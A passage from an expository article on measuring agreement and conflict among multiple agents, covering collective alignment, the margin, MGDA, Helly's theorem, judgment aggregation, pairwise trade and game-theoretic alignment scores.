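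The paper's first case study has three agents: a customer, a shop, and the shop's recommender system. When the customer orders groceries, all three have similar interests, and each pair's conflict value is 0.1. In the household section, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, the shop wants to clear its stock, and the recommender's objective is to maximise the value of the basket. The conflict values there are 0.5 between customer and shop, 0.9 between customer and recommender, and 0.3 between shop and recommender. After weighting, misalignment is 0.09 for groceries, 0.42 for household items, and 0.26 overall. The separate scores are more informative than the overall one, since the conflict between customer and recommender accounts for more than half of the household figure. Kierans and colleagues chose the conflict values and weights by judgement, so the example illustrates the method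 rather than measuring a real shop.

In the second case study, a self-driving car meets a pedestrian in a driving simulator. The eight problem areas are the eight kinds of event that the simulator penalises, such as hitting a pedestrian or running a red light. Both parties want to avoid all eight, but Kierans and colleagues assume that they may conflict over how to do so. The car's weights come from the simulator's penalties, and the pedestrian's are estimates. In a simulated population of 1,000, misalignment was low at almost every ratio of cars to pedestrians, even with the conflict values at their maximum.

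The low scores come from averaging over areas that hardly matter. For one car and one pedestrian in complete conflict, the formula gives 0.70 for pedestrian collisions but only 0.21 overall, because the other seven areas have low weights. Adding eight more areas that nobody cares about would halve the overall score. A low overall score can therefore hide a serious conflict over the most important area.

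The model can also miss conflicts that involve more than two agents. Suppose the three agents who share 90 hours of computer time each need at least 45. Any two of them can have what they need, so every conflict value is 0 and so is the misalignment score, which Kierans and colleagues interpret as perfect alignment. But the three can't all have what they need, so they form a minimal conflicting set. The model also leaves out differences in power between agents and goals that help one another.

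### Collective alignment

Sourbut and colleagues compare each agent with the group's average objective instead of with the other agents one at a time. Let eᵢ be agent i's normalised utility and sᵢ the strength of its preferences, meaning the length of its utility vector before it is scaled to length 1. The group's average objective is

$$\mu=\frac{\sum_i s_i\,e_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

and collective alignment is 1 minus the average distance from it, again weighted by strength:

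$$\mathrm{CA}=1-\sum_i\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}\,\lVert\mu-e_i\rVert$$

Collective alignment is 1 exactly when all the agents have the same preferences, and 0 when their utilities cancel out. For two agents of equal strength, each agent's distance from the average is half the distance between them, so collective alignment equals individual alignment, the measure Sourbut and colleagues use to compare an agent with its principal.

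Unlike a cosine, this score requires a shared unit of utility. If three identical agents face one opponent and all four have equally strong preferences, collective alignment is 0.25. Multiplying the opponent's utility by three lowers the score to 0, although nobody's preferences have changed. Sourbut and colleagues deliberately give more weight to stronger preferences so that the score tracks the group's total welfare. They acknowledge that for artificial agents there may be no fact about how one agent's utility compares with another's. They answer that any way of cooperating implies some rate of exchange between the agents' utilities, which might come from their principals' instructions or from the prices of goods.

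When strengths are equal and distances are Euclidean, collective alignment is also tied closely to R. The average vector then has length R and each agent's vector has length 1, so every agent's distance from the average is between 1 − R and 1 + R. The mean of the squared distances is always 1 − R². These two facts imply that

$$1-\sqrt{1-R^2}\;\le\;\mathrm{CA}\;\le\;R^2$$

For a given R, the score is lowest when all the agents are equally far from the average and highest when each agent is either exactly aligned with the average or exactly opposed to it. So among groups with the same average cosine, collective alignment is higher when the disagreement is concentrated in a few agents.

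### What collective alignment guarantees

Sourbut and colleagues connect the score to welfare, which they define as the agents' average utility. Ideal welfare, w₊, is the average the agents would get if each could have its own favourite outcome. Maximal welfare, w⋆, is the highest average that any one outcome gives. They prove that with m agents,

$$w_+-w_\star\;\le\;\frac{K\sum_i s_i}{m}\,(1-\mathrm{CA})$$

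where K depends on how one measures length. The proof compares each agent with the average objective. At its favourite outcome, an agent's normalised utility exceeds the average objective by at most K times its distance from that objective. And the average objective is never higher at an agent's favourite outcome than at the outcome that is best for the group.

For the two self-driving cars, ideal welfare is 6, because each car does best with the autobahn to itself. Maximal welfare is 4, reached when one car gets 6 and the other gets 2. In their worked example, Sourbut and colleagues measure a vector's length by its largest entry, which makes each car's strength 3, K equal to 1 and collective alignment 1/3. The bound is then 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the gap between ideal and maximal welfare. With Euclidean length the bound is 2.83, which still holds but is looser.

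A small gap means that some outcome is nearly ideal for everyone, but the agents may not reach it. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a family of games based on the Traveller's Dilemma. In the usual version, two agents each claim a whole number of euros from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 2 euros more and the higher claimant gets 2 euros less. Against any claim above 2, the best reply is to claim one euro less. Both claiming 2 is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of claims where neither agent gains by changing its own claim alone.

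Both agents could have had 100 euros. Their objectives are almost the same, because their payoffs never differ by more than 4 euros. The cosine is 0.986, and collective alignment is 0.92. Yet the equilibrium loses 98 of the 101 euros between the lowest and highest payoffs. If the agents may claim up to 1,000 euros, collective alignment rises to 0.99 and the share lost rises to 99.7%. Collective alignment and the share lost both approach 1 as the range of claims grows. The welfare bound holds for every range, because ideal welfare is only 1 euro above maximal welfare.

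How well the agents act therefore requires separate measures. Sourbut and colleagues define an agent's individual capability as the share of its attainable utility that it gets, given what the others do. Collective capability is how far the agents improve on their worst equilibrium, as a share of the gap between that equilibrium and maximum welfare. In the Traveller's Dilemma, agents with perfect individual capability and no collective capability each get a payoff of 2.

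Their main theorem limits how far the principals' welfare can fall below its maximum. The limit is the sum of four terms, for misalignment between agents and their principals, individual mistakes by agents, failure to coordinate, and poor calibration. Calibration concerns the ratio of the strength of a principal's preferences to that of its agent's. In the car example, both agents have a strength of 3, but the passengers have strengths of 1 and 3. Even if each car's preferences matched its passenger's apart from strength, cars that maximised their own total could make a trade that harms the second passenger more than it helps the first. The calibration term is zero if the ratios are all equal or if the agents' collective alignment is 1.

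Sourbut and colleagues tested the theory on random games, which they generated by drawing random utility vectors and adjusting the angles between them to get chosen levels of alignment. In the main experiment, they varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9, with 25 games of about ten outcomes at each step. The principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games, and collective alignment limited welfare even when everything else was favourable. The same pattern appeared in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the bounds were looser.

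Random games are a mild test because an agent's utility at one outcome is independent of its utility at the next. The trap in the Traveller's Dilemma depends on a long series of neighbouring outcomes, at each of which one agent can gain by undercutting the other. Such a case would barely affect an average over random games, so the experiments don't show that a high score is reliable in a game with a known structure.

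Sourbut and colleagues also estimated the measures from samples of outcomes and payoffs in 100 random games of various sizes. Their estimates were far more accurate for alignment than for capability. Measuring capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved, and agents with fixed abilities may never produce the better outcomes.

### The margin

None of these scores is zero exactly when a group lacks a common improvement direction. The margin is. For agents with unit vectors e₁ to eₘ, it is the cosine between the best shared direction and the agent that direction serves least:

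$$\text{margin}=\max_{\lVert d\rVert\le 1}\;\min_i\; e_i\cdot d$$

Allowing d to be shorter than 1 includes the option of changing nothing, so the margin is 0 when no direction helps everyone.

The margin equals the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the unit vectors. Let p be the hull's closest point to the origin. The proof of Gordan's theorem showed that eᵢ·p is at least ‖p‖² for every agent, so if p isn't zero, moving in its direction gives every agent a cosine of at least ‖p‖. No other direction gives a higher minimum cosine. Since p is a weighted average of the agents' vectors, p·d is the same weighted average of their gains along d. The smallest gain can't exceed that average, which is at most ‖p‖ when d has a length of at most 1.

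In the street example, the closest point is halfway between the vectors of the residents' and courier's agents, at (0.7, 0.1). Its length, 0.71, is the margin. The best shared change is seven parts resurfacing to one part night deliveries. The grocer's agent gets no weight in this average, but its cosine with the direction is 0.88, higher than the other two agents'. Moving along the plain sum of the three vectors would give the residents' agent a cosine of only 0.55.

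Every weighted average of the vectors is in the hull, so its length is at least the margin. With equal weights, that length is R. Like a utilitarian rule, R considers the average: it is the largest average gain that a step of length 1 can give the agents. The margin is closer to an egalitarian rule because it is the largest gain that such a step can give every agent.

*Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins*, a 2014 paper, extends Gordan's theorem in two ways. First, if every direction gives some agent a cosine of γ or less, then some weighted average of the vectors has a length of at most γ. Second, if every direction gives some agent a cosine of −γ or less, the hull contains a ball of radius γ around the origin. Here γ measures how firmly the group lacks a common direction. For three vectors 120° apart in a plane, γ is 0.5, so small changes to the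 agents' objectives would not create a direction that helps all three. For three identical agents and one opposed, the hull is a line segment through the origin and γ is 0. Slightly tilting the opposed agent's objective would create a common direction, though only a poor one.

### Finding the best shared direction

The multiple gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA, which Désidéri introduced in 2012, looks for this direction at every step of training. *Multiple Wasserstein Gradient Descent Algorithm for Multi-Objective Distributional Optimization* (2025) describes its goal as maximising the smallest improvement across all objectives. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) gives the equivalent form, which is to find weights λᵢ that are zero or more, add up to 1, and minimise

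$$\Bigl\lVert\sum_i\lambda_i\,g_i\Bigr\rVert^2$$

MGDA updates the parameters using the weighted sum of the task gradients that has the smallest length. According to the survey *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024), Sener and Koltun's version for neural networks solves for the weights and applies the method only to the parameters that the tasks share. With a dozen tasks and a million parameters, it chooses 12 weights instead of a million coordinates.

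For any choice of weights, the margin is at most the length of the weighted average and at least the worst-served agent's cosine with that average. For the street agents, equal weights put the margin between 0.55 and 0.78. Better weights narrow this range until both ends reach 0.71.

MGDA finds the margin only if all the gradients have the same length. In the earlier example, two agents have gradients (2, −1) and (−20, −10), and the second agent's utility is in units a tenth as large. MGDA puts 94% of the weight on the first agent and moves along about (0.64, −1.56). Both agents gain the same number of units of utility, but the second agent's units are worth much less, so the cosines are 0.75 for the first agent and 0.08 for the second. If we scale both gradients to length 1, the best direction is (0, −1), with a cosine of 0.45 for each agent.

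MGDA stops at a Pareto stationary state, where no small change helps everyone, but this can be too early. If one agent has already reached its best state, its gradient is zero, so putting all the weight on that agent makes the weighted sum zero. MGDA then halts even if the other agents could all gain without making that agent worse off. Le and Ta (2025), in *Toward Finding Strong Pareto Optimal Policies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that stopping at such weakly optimal states is common when several agents learn together. They also show that algorithms in which each agent optimises only its own reward can settle on poor results, so agents have to take one another's rewards into account. Their modified algorithm, MGDA++, is designed to avoid stopping at weakly optimal states. They prove that it reaches states where no agent can gain without another losing, but only for two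 smooth, convex objectives. For larger groups, the evidence is that it outperformed other methods in simulated grid worlds.

Another difficulty is that learners usually have only estimates of their gradients, as *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* points out. In a network with many parameters, independent errors are nearly at right angles to one another. Large errors therefore push all measured cosines towards zero, so closely aligned agents look less aligned than they are and opposed agents look less opposed.

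### Two groups with the same average

Consider two groups of four agents, all with objectives of equal strength. In the first, each agent cares about a different project, and the projects don't compete for resources, so the four objective vectors are at right angles to each other. In the second, three agents have the same objective and the fourth has the opposite one.

| Score | Four at right angles | Three identical, one opposed | Question |
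| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average cosine | 0 | 0 | How similar are two agents drawn at random? |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much can one step raise the average utility? |
| Chance of conflict, (1 − c)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | How likely are two agents drawn at random to conflict? |
| Collective alignment | 0.13 | 0.25 | How close are the agents to their average objective? |
| Margin | 0.5 | 0 | How much can one step give every agent? |

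In the first group, the cosines are all 0. In the second, three are 1 and three are −1, so the average is again 0. The first three scores depend only on the average cosine and the size of the group, so they are the same for both groups.

The first group has the higher margin, because a step that advances all four projects equally gives each agent half the gain it would get from a step in its own preferred direction. In the second group, any step that helps the majority harms the fourth agent.

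Collective alignment puts the groups in the opposite order. Each agent in the first group is 0.87 from the average objective. In the second, the three allies are 0.5 away and the opponent is 1.5 away, which averages 0.75. When R is 0.5, collective alignment must be between 0.13 and 0.25, and the first group has the lowest possible score and the second the highest. Yet if the agents can take any step of length 1, the best average gain is 0.5 in both groups. The scores differ because collective alignment averages distances. If it averaged squared distances, the average would be 0.75 for both groups.

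For agents who can each veto a change, the margin is the relevant score. If a majority can act and compensate the loser, R is more useful, as long as the agents' utilities share a unit. You can't tell from either score that the second group consists of two camps, each in perfect internal agreement. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, argue that when people's values differ substantially, a single consensus may represent nobody well. In their method, each agent states how far it is willing to concede, and the agents sort themselves into several groups, each with its own agreement. Using data from two surveys of people's values, they report much higher individual utilities than with existing methods. Some improvement is expected because members of a like-minded group have less to concede.

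### How the margin falls as the group grows

If m agents' vectors are all at right angles, the squared length of a weighted average is the sum of the squared weights. This is smallest when the weights are equal, at 1/m, so

$$\text{margin}=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}$$

Four such agents have a margin of 0.5, 25 have 0.2, and 100 have 0.1. Every group has an average cosine of 0 and strong pairwise agreement.

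A smaller margin also shortens the step that is safe for everyone. If all the gradients have the same length, the earlier bound on a safe step is proportional to the margin. With 100 agents at right angles, the limit is a tenth of the limit for one agent alone. The largest gain that the bound guarantees to each agent is proportional to the square of the margin, so it is a hundredth as large. A common improvement direction still exists, but following it may help each agent very little before the agents have to recalculate.

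A little positive agreement between every pair prevents this decline. If every cosine is at least q, where q is above zero, the margin is at least

$$\sqrt{q+\frac{1-q}{m}}$$

which stays above √q however many agents join. If every pair has a cosine of at least 0.25, a group of any size has a shared direction that gives each agent more than half of what it would gain by steering alone.

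## When the agents must choose from a limited set of options

Agents often have to choose from a short list of options, and a direction that would help them all may not lead to any option on the list. In the street example, the best shared change was seven parts resurfacing to one part night deliveries. If the council can only permit night deliveries or leave the street as it is, that mixture is unavailable, and the only possible change harms the residents' agent.

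Suppose three software assistants have to pick a meeting time from three slots. Ana's assistant accepts slots 1 and 2, Ben's accepts 2 and 3, and Carla's accepts 1 and 3. Any two assistants share a slot, but no slot suits all three.

### Minimal conflicting sets

The three assistants form a minimal conflicting set, because they can't all be satisfied but any two of them can. If every agent accepts at least one option, checking pairs is enough exactly when no minimal conflicting set has more than two members. To see why, take any group that can't agree and remove agents one at a time until removing any other would let the rest agree. The agents left form a minimal conflicting set. If there are two of them, checking pairs finds the conflict. If there are three or more, every pair among them passes the check, though the whole set conflicts. By the same argument, checking groups of k is enough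 exactly when no minimal conflicting set has more than k members.

A minimal conflicting set can't have more members than there are options. For each member, some option suits everyone else in the set but not that member, and these options are all different. With two options, checking pairs is therefore enough to find any conflict. With ten, even checking every group of nine can miss one. If ten agents each reject only one option, and each rejects a different one, any nine of them share an acceptable option but all ten don't.

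When the list of options is short, one can ask every agent about every option. This becomes impractical when each option combines many decisions, since thirty yes-or-no decisions make over a billion options. Ekenberg (1996), in *Reasonable Goals*, describes software agents as in conflict when they have no common goals, and shows that detecting such conflicts is computationally hard. Even a restricted version of the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, though he expects good theorem provers to handle most cases.

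Ekenberg's test for conflict compares two agents at a time. It requires every goal state of one agent to be compatible with some goal state of the other, which is stricter than requiring them to share an option. It can still miss a conflict among three agents. Suppose three transmitters have two radio channels, and any two transmitters must use different channels. Every pair passes the test, because whatever channel one transmitter uses, the second can use the other, but this leaves no channel for the third.

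### Helly's theorem

Checking pairs is enough when each agent accepts an unbroken range on a line. Suppose several assistants have to agree on a room's temperature, and every two of them share an acceptable one. Let a be the highest of their lower limits and b the lowest of their upper limits. The two agents with these limits share some temperature, so a is at most b, and every temperature from a to b suits everyone. This argument doesn't apply to the meeting slots because Carla's assistant accepts slots 1 and 3 but not slot 2.

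The same argument works for several features, such as temperature, humidity and brightness, if each agent sets a separate range for each feature and the group can combine the values freely. But what an agent accepts for one feature often depends on another. For example, an agent might accept a warm room only if it is also dry.

Helly's theorem, which Eduard Helly discovered in 1913, applies when each agent's set of acceptable options is convex, meaning that an agent that accepts two options also accepts everything on the straight line between them. In n dimensions, if every n + 1 agents in a finite group share an acceptable option, so does the whole group. In the plane, checking every pair of agents isn't enough. If three agents each accept only the points on a different side of a triangle, every two of them share a corner, but no point is acceptable to all three.

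To prove the result for four agents in a plane, where every three agents share a point, let p₁ be a point that suits everyone except perhaps agent 1, and define p₂, p₃ and p₄ in the same way. Either two of the segments between these points cross, or one point lies in the triangle formed by the others. (These cases include points that coincide or lie on a line.) Suppose the segment from p₁ to p₂ crosses the segment from p₃ to p₄. Both p₁ and p₂ suit agents 3 and 4, so by convexity the whole segment between them suits those agents. The segment from p₃ to p₄ suits agents 1 and 2 for the same reason, so the crossing point suits all four. If instead p₁ lies in the triangle formed by the other points, it suits agent 1 by convexity, because all three corners do, and it suits the other agents by definition.

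When each of an option's n features must be a whole number, the size of the groups that must be checked for a shared acceptable option rises from n + 1 to 2ⁿ, a result known as Doignon's theorem. With ten features, one may have to check groups of 1,024 agents instead of 11. Suppose a council can fund or refuse each of two projects, and each of four agents rejects a different one of the four combinations. Any three agents share an acceptable combination, but all four together do not. If the council could fund projects in part, and each agent accepted every mixture of the combinations it accepts, half-funding both projects would suit everyone.

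### Voting on one issue at a time

Minimal conflicting sets also determine when a group can safely settle a question by voting on its parts. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) gives the example of three judges in a contract case. They must decide whether the defendant had a duty not to do something, whether the defendant did it, and whether the defendant is liable. By law, the defendant is liable exactly when the first two answers are both yes.

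| | Duty? | Did it? | Liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority's answers aren't. Any two of those answers are compatible, so the three form a minimal conflicting set.

Nehring and Puppe (2010), in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, state the general condition: majority voting on each issue always produces a consistent result if and only if the number of voters is odd and no minimal conflicting set of answers has more than two members. Any two majorities share at least one voter, who holds both winning answers, so those answers must be compatible. Three majorities may have no voter in common, as in the court case, where they are judges 1 and 2, judges 1 and 3, and judges 2 and 3. The meeting slots follow the same pattern.

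A higher threshold can solve the problem. One of Nehring and Puppe's examples concerns elections to a committee. Suppose at least one of three candidates must win a seat. If three voters each support a different candidate, a majority rejects every candidate and the committee is empty. But if rejecting a candidate takes more than two thirds of the votes, fewer than a third of the voters can oppose any rejection that passes. If all three rejections passed, at least one voter must have supported an empty committee, which the rules don't allow. If the largest minimal conflicting set has k members, the threshold must exceed 1 − 1/k, which is 90% when k is 10.

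The result also depends on how one divides a question into issues. Suppose voters rank several options, with ties allowed. If the issues are whether each option is at least as good as each other option, only dictatorship satisfies Nehring and Puppe's conditions on a voting rule. One can also describe a ranking by the groups of options that make up its bottom part, such as the worst option, then the worst two. Groups fit together in a ranking if, for every two groups, one contains the other. Because this condition applies to pairs, majority voting on the groups is consistent. Nehring and Puppe leave readers to judge whether this solves the problem of combining rankings.

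### The parity example

Two groups of agents can look identical in every pairwise comparison even though only one group has an option that everyone likes. The three signs for each outcome in the table show whether agents 1, 2 and 3 like it (+) or dislike it (−).

| Outcome | Even world | Odd world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | + + + | − − − |
| 2 | + − − | − + + |
| 3 | − + − | + − + |
| 4 | − − + | + + − |

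Each outcome has an even number of dislikes in the even world and an odd number in the odd world. In both worlds, any two agents both like one outcome, both dislike one and disagree about two, so all pairwise statistics are the same. But only the even world has an outcome that all three agents like. The last three outcomes of the odd world match the meeting slots, where each agent rejects a different option.

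If liking an outcome is worth 1 and disliking it is worth −1, all the cosines are 0 in both worlds. The group scores from the previous section are also the same in both worlds, because they depend only on the cosines when preferences are equally strong and distances are Euclidean. R and the margin are 0.58, and collective alignment is 0.18.

The margin is the same because it measures how fast all the agents can gain, without considering how far they can go. Suppose each world starts with a lottery that gives every outcome a probability of 1/4, so every agent expects 0. In the even world, the best shared change moves probability to outcome 1, and can continue until outcome 1 is certain and each agent gets 1. In the odd world, the best shared change moves probability away from outcome 1, and has to stop when that probability reaches zero. The other three outcomes then have a probability of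 1/3 each, so every agent expects

$$\frac{1+1-1}{3}=\frac13$$

Allowing lotteries therefore changes whether the agents in the odd world can agree. If failing to agree is worth 0 to each of them, no single outcome is better than that for all three, but this lottery is. No lottery can give every agent more than 1/3, because no outcome has a total value above 1.

The agreement has to be binding, since whichever outcome the lottery picks, one agent will dislike it and want to withdraw. The agreement also depends on how strongly the agents feel. If a disliked outcome is worth −3 instead of −1, the lottery is worth −1/3 to each agent, and they would do better to refuse it.

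Checking every pair of agents is still not enough when they can choose by lottery. Suppose each meeting assistant accepts any lottery that gives it at least a 70% chance of a suitable slot. Any two assistants would accept a lottery that always picks the slot they share. But every slot suits exactly two assistants, so the three assistants' chances always add up to 200%, less than the 210% needed to give each of them 70%. Lotteries over n options form a convex set with n − 1 dimensions, so by Helly's theorem we must check groups of n agents, the same size as without lotteries.

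The parity example extends to any number of agents. With ten, each world has 512 outcomes, and for any nine agents, every combination of likes and dislikes appears exactly once in each world. We therefore cannot tell from data about groups of nine or fewer which world has an outcome that all ten like. But the lottery in the odd world gets better as the group grows. With ten agents, a random choice among the ten outcomes that only one agent dislikes is worth 0.8 to each agent.

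### When no pair can trade but three agents can

In all these examples, adding an agent to a group adds a requirement but no new options. In trade, each new agent also brings goods, so checking only pairs can lead to the opposite error. Three agents may be able to gain from a swap even when no two of them can.

Goldman and Starr (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, give an example with three traders and three goods. With names for the goods, it looks like this:

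| Agent | Holds | Value of an apple | Value of a loaf | Value of a cheese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Apple, loaf | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Loaf, cheese | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | Apple, cheese | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Agent A has a loaf, B has some cheese, and C has an apple. Each agent values its own item at 1. A would prefer the apple, B the loaf, and C the cheese, which they value at 2, and each has no use for the remaining item. Any swap between two agents therefore helps one and harms the other. But if A gives its loaf to B, B gives its cheese to C, and C gives its apple to A, all three get the item they prefer.

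Goldman and Starr call an allocation t-wise optimal if no group of t agents can redistribute its own goods so that at least one member gains and none loses. The allocation in the table is pairwise optimal (t = 2) but not 3-wise optimal. When t is the total number of agents, t-wise optimality is the same as Pareto optimality.

The example depends on each agent having none of one good. If B also had an apple, it could swap that apple for A's loaf. The zeros in the agents' values matter less, and small positive numbers would work just as well.

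### When trade in pairs is enough

Several theorems give conditions on agents' holdings under which pairwise optimality implies Pareto optimality. They assume smooth utilities and convex preferences, along with some technical conditions. Trout Rader proved that it is enough for one agent to hold some of every good, since that agent can act as an intermediary for everyone else. *Bilateral Trading, Processes, Pairwise Optimality, and Pareto Optimality* (Feldman, 1973) shows that it is also enough for every agent to hold some of one good that they all value, which then works like money.

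Suppose A, B and C also have a few coins, each worth 1 to its holder. A buys C's apple for 1.5 coins, and each gains 0.5. Then B buys A's loaf and C buys B's cheese, also for 1.5 coins each. Every agent ends up with as many coins as it started with, and the goods end up where the three-way swap would have put them.

In general, once no two agents can gain by trading, everyone who holds apples must value them at the same number of coins, and nobody else can value them more, because otherwise two agents could still gain by trading. This shared value is the price of apples, and every other good has a price in the same way. An agent can gain from rearranging the goods further only if the goods it receives cost more than those it gives up. But the goods received across the whole group are the same as the goods given up, so some other agent must receive goods that cost less than those it gives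 up, and that agent loses.

Goldman and Starr prove that agents and goods can exchange roles without affecting whether pairs are enough, so Rader's and Feldman's theorems are two versions of the same result. They also generalise both theorems by showing that groups of t are enough if some agent lacks at most t − 2 of the goods, or if at most t − 2 agents lack some particular good. In the example, A lacks only cheese, so groups of three are enough. Groups as large as the number of goods are enough whatever the agents hold.

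Another of their theorems shows that if, for a given pattern of holdings, pairwise trade can miss a gain involving any number of agents, then under some preferences it misses a gain that just three agents could make. So to find out whether pairs are enough for every possible set of preferences, we only need to compare pairs with groups of three. This doesn't work when the preferences are already given, because the only remaining trade may need four agents. Goldman and Starr left open the exact condition on holdings for pairs to be enough.

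These theorems describe where trading stops, but agents must also be able to reach that point. *Money and the Decentralization of Exchange* (Ostroy and Starr, 1974) studies agents who meet in pairs a limited number of times and must give equal value for whatever they receive. No decentralised procedure brings every such economy to its equilibrium, but one does if the economy has money. *Reaching an equilibrium of prices and holdings of goods* (Deride, Jofré and Rockafellar, 2023) proves that repeated trades between pairs, each exchanging one good for money, lead to agreed prices and a Pareto optimal allocation in the limit. The proof requires that every agent always needs some money and that all agents and goods keep getting their turn. In the paper's simulations, the same starting holdings led to different final allocations, depending on who met whom.

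Deride and colleagues also criticise earlier models in which agents trade in the direction that raises their utility fastest, because they see no reason why an agent's behaviour should depend on the units used to measure the goods.

The structure of the permitted trades can also prevent a good result. In the model in *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025), agents trade in pairs, and it is possible that none of the allocations at which trade stops is Pareto optimal.

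When goods are indivisible, trades between two agents may miss gains available to a larger group, even if the agents can pay each other. Suppose one agent owns a left shoe and another owns the matching right shoe, and each values its shoe at 3. A third agent would pay 10 for the pair but nothing for a single shoe. No two agents can make a profitable deal, but all three together could gain 4. *Quality of local equilibria in discrete exchange economies* (2018) studies markets where agents sell one item at a time for money. Such sales can stop at an allocation that only more complicated trades could improve, such as sales of bundles or deals among three or more agents. Reaching that allocation can also take exponentially many sales.

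Conditions on pairs can still be useful when agents' contributions depend on one another like this. *Essays on Economic Design and Coalition Formation* examines whether workers who care who their colleagues are, and firms that need several workers at once, can form stable coalitions, meaning that no group would rather leave and form its own. The main part of its sufficient condition for stability is that whenever two agents both belong to each of two possible coalitions, they prefer the same one.

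## When each agent acts separately

Agents that could agree on an outcome often can't choose it together, because each controls only its own actions and the outcome depends on what they all do. This is why the two self-driving cars ended up in a jam, even though the cosine between their objectives was slightly positive.

### Turner's question

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner asked how to measure the alignment of two players in a game. Common-payoff games should get the highest score and constant-sum games the lowest, and rescaling either player's payoffs shouldn't change the score. The right score for games in between, such as the prisoner's dilemma, is less clear.

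In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents either cooperates or defects. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both defect and get 1 each.

One answer to Turner's question is the correlation between the two players' payoffs. If all four outcomes count equally, the correlation is about −0.69 here and negative in every prisoner's dilemma. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but they disagree more strongly about which of them should be the lone defector, and no other pair of outcomes contributes positively to the correlation.

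The size of the correlation is a poor guide to how much the players lose by defecting. If the payoffs are 11, 10, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the correlation rises to −0.20. Both players still defect, but each now gets 9 less than if both had cooperated, instead of 2 less.

Turner had other objections. The correlation is the same for both players, although one may serve the other's interests without getting the same in return. It also ignores how the players choose, so outcomes that they would never reach can determine the result. In the following game, the row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

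| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Bottom | −20, 20 | 1, 1 |

The row player does better with top whatever the column player does. If the column player knows this, it picks right, and both get 2. But the correlation is about −0.996, almost entirely because of a cell in a row that the row player will never choose.

Weighting each outcome by its probability in actual play doesn't solve the problem. If both players' choices are certain, a single outcome has all the weight, so neither payoff varies and the correlation is undefined.

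### How far one player's choice serves the other

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed scoring a choice instead of a whole game. Let α be player A's strategy and β be player B's, where a strategy may involve chance. The alignment of B with A is

$$a_{B/A}(\alpha,\beta)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\times\beta}[u_A]-\min_{\beta'}\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\times\beta'}[u_A]}{\max_{\beta'}\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\times\beta'}[u_A]-\min_{\beta'}\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\times\beta'}[u_A]}$$

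The numerator is how much better A does than if B had made the worst choice for A. The denominator is the gap between the worst and best that B could have done for A. In the prisoner's dilemma, B scores 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whatever A does. If B cooperates with 30% probability, it scores 0.3.

The formula doesn't contain B's own objective, but one can include it by assuming that B makes the choice that is best for itself. B then scores 1 in a common-payoff game and 0 in a constant-sum game, as Turner wanted. Without that assumption, B could score 1 in a constant-sum game by losing on purpose.

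One could instead assume that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, but the score is then sometimes undefined. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and A wins if the sides match. At the only equilibrium, both players choose at random. A's chance of winning is 50% whatever B does, so the formula gives 0/0. Kosoy avoids this by letting B choose after seeing A's strategy. If A always shows heads, B shows tails and scores 0.

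Turner thinks Kosoy's measure solved the problem. Critics replied that it shows whether a particular choice was good for A, while Turner's question was about the players' incentives. Some also argued that if the numbers in the table are utilities, a player that doesn't try to maximise them isn't playing that game, so the table already contains everything there is to know about alignment. Turner answered that a player can have preferences without always acting on them. Both readings are coherent, but the critics' reading requires only the players' objectives, while Kosoy's measure also requires their behaviour.

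Kosoy's measure doesn't account for how much payoff a player would give up by helping. When both players are defecting in the original prisoner's dilemma, B can switch to cooperation, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises A's by 4. B would therefore switch if it valued each unit of A's payoff at more than a quarter of a unit of its own. In another game, the score could also be 0 when B refused to help even though helping would not have lowered its own payoff. The ratio of B's loss to A's gain distinguishes the two cases, but it requires a shared unit of utility.

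### One-sided alignment

Suppose two agents share a server, and each decides whether to run a job. B's job produces a cleaned dataset that is worth 1 to each agent. A's job is worth 1 to A, but it slows the server, which costs B 1. Let x be 1 if A runs its job and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be the same for B. Then

$$u_A=x+y,\qquad u_B=y-x$$

Each agent does best by running its job. B's choice is the best possible for A, so B scores 1, while A's choice is the worst possible for B, so A scores 0. The correlation of their payoffs is 0, as it would be for two agents that had no effect on each other.

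Scores can also differ between outcomes of the same game. In a stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter gets 3 from hunting a hare, whatever the other does, and 0 from hunting a stag alone. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stags, and also for both to hunt hares. If both hunt stags, each scores 1. If both hunt hares, the score is undefined, because neither hunter can help or harm the other by changing its choice. Measuring the whole game requires choosing one of these outcomes or combining them somehow.

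### Conflict and poor coordination

Jacob Stavrianos and Turner approached the question through the players' total payoff. For any outcome a,

$$\sum_i u_i(a)\;\le\;\max_{a'}\sum_i u_i(a')\;\le\;\sum_i\max_{a'}u_i(a')$$

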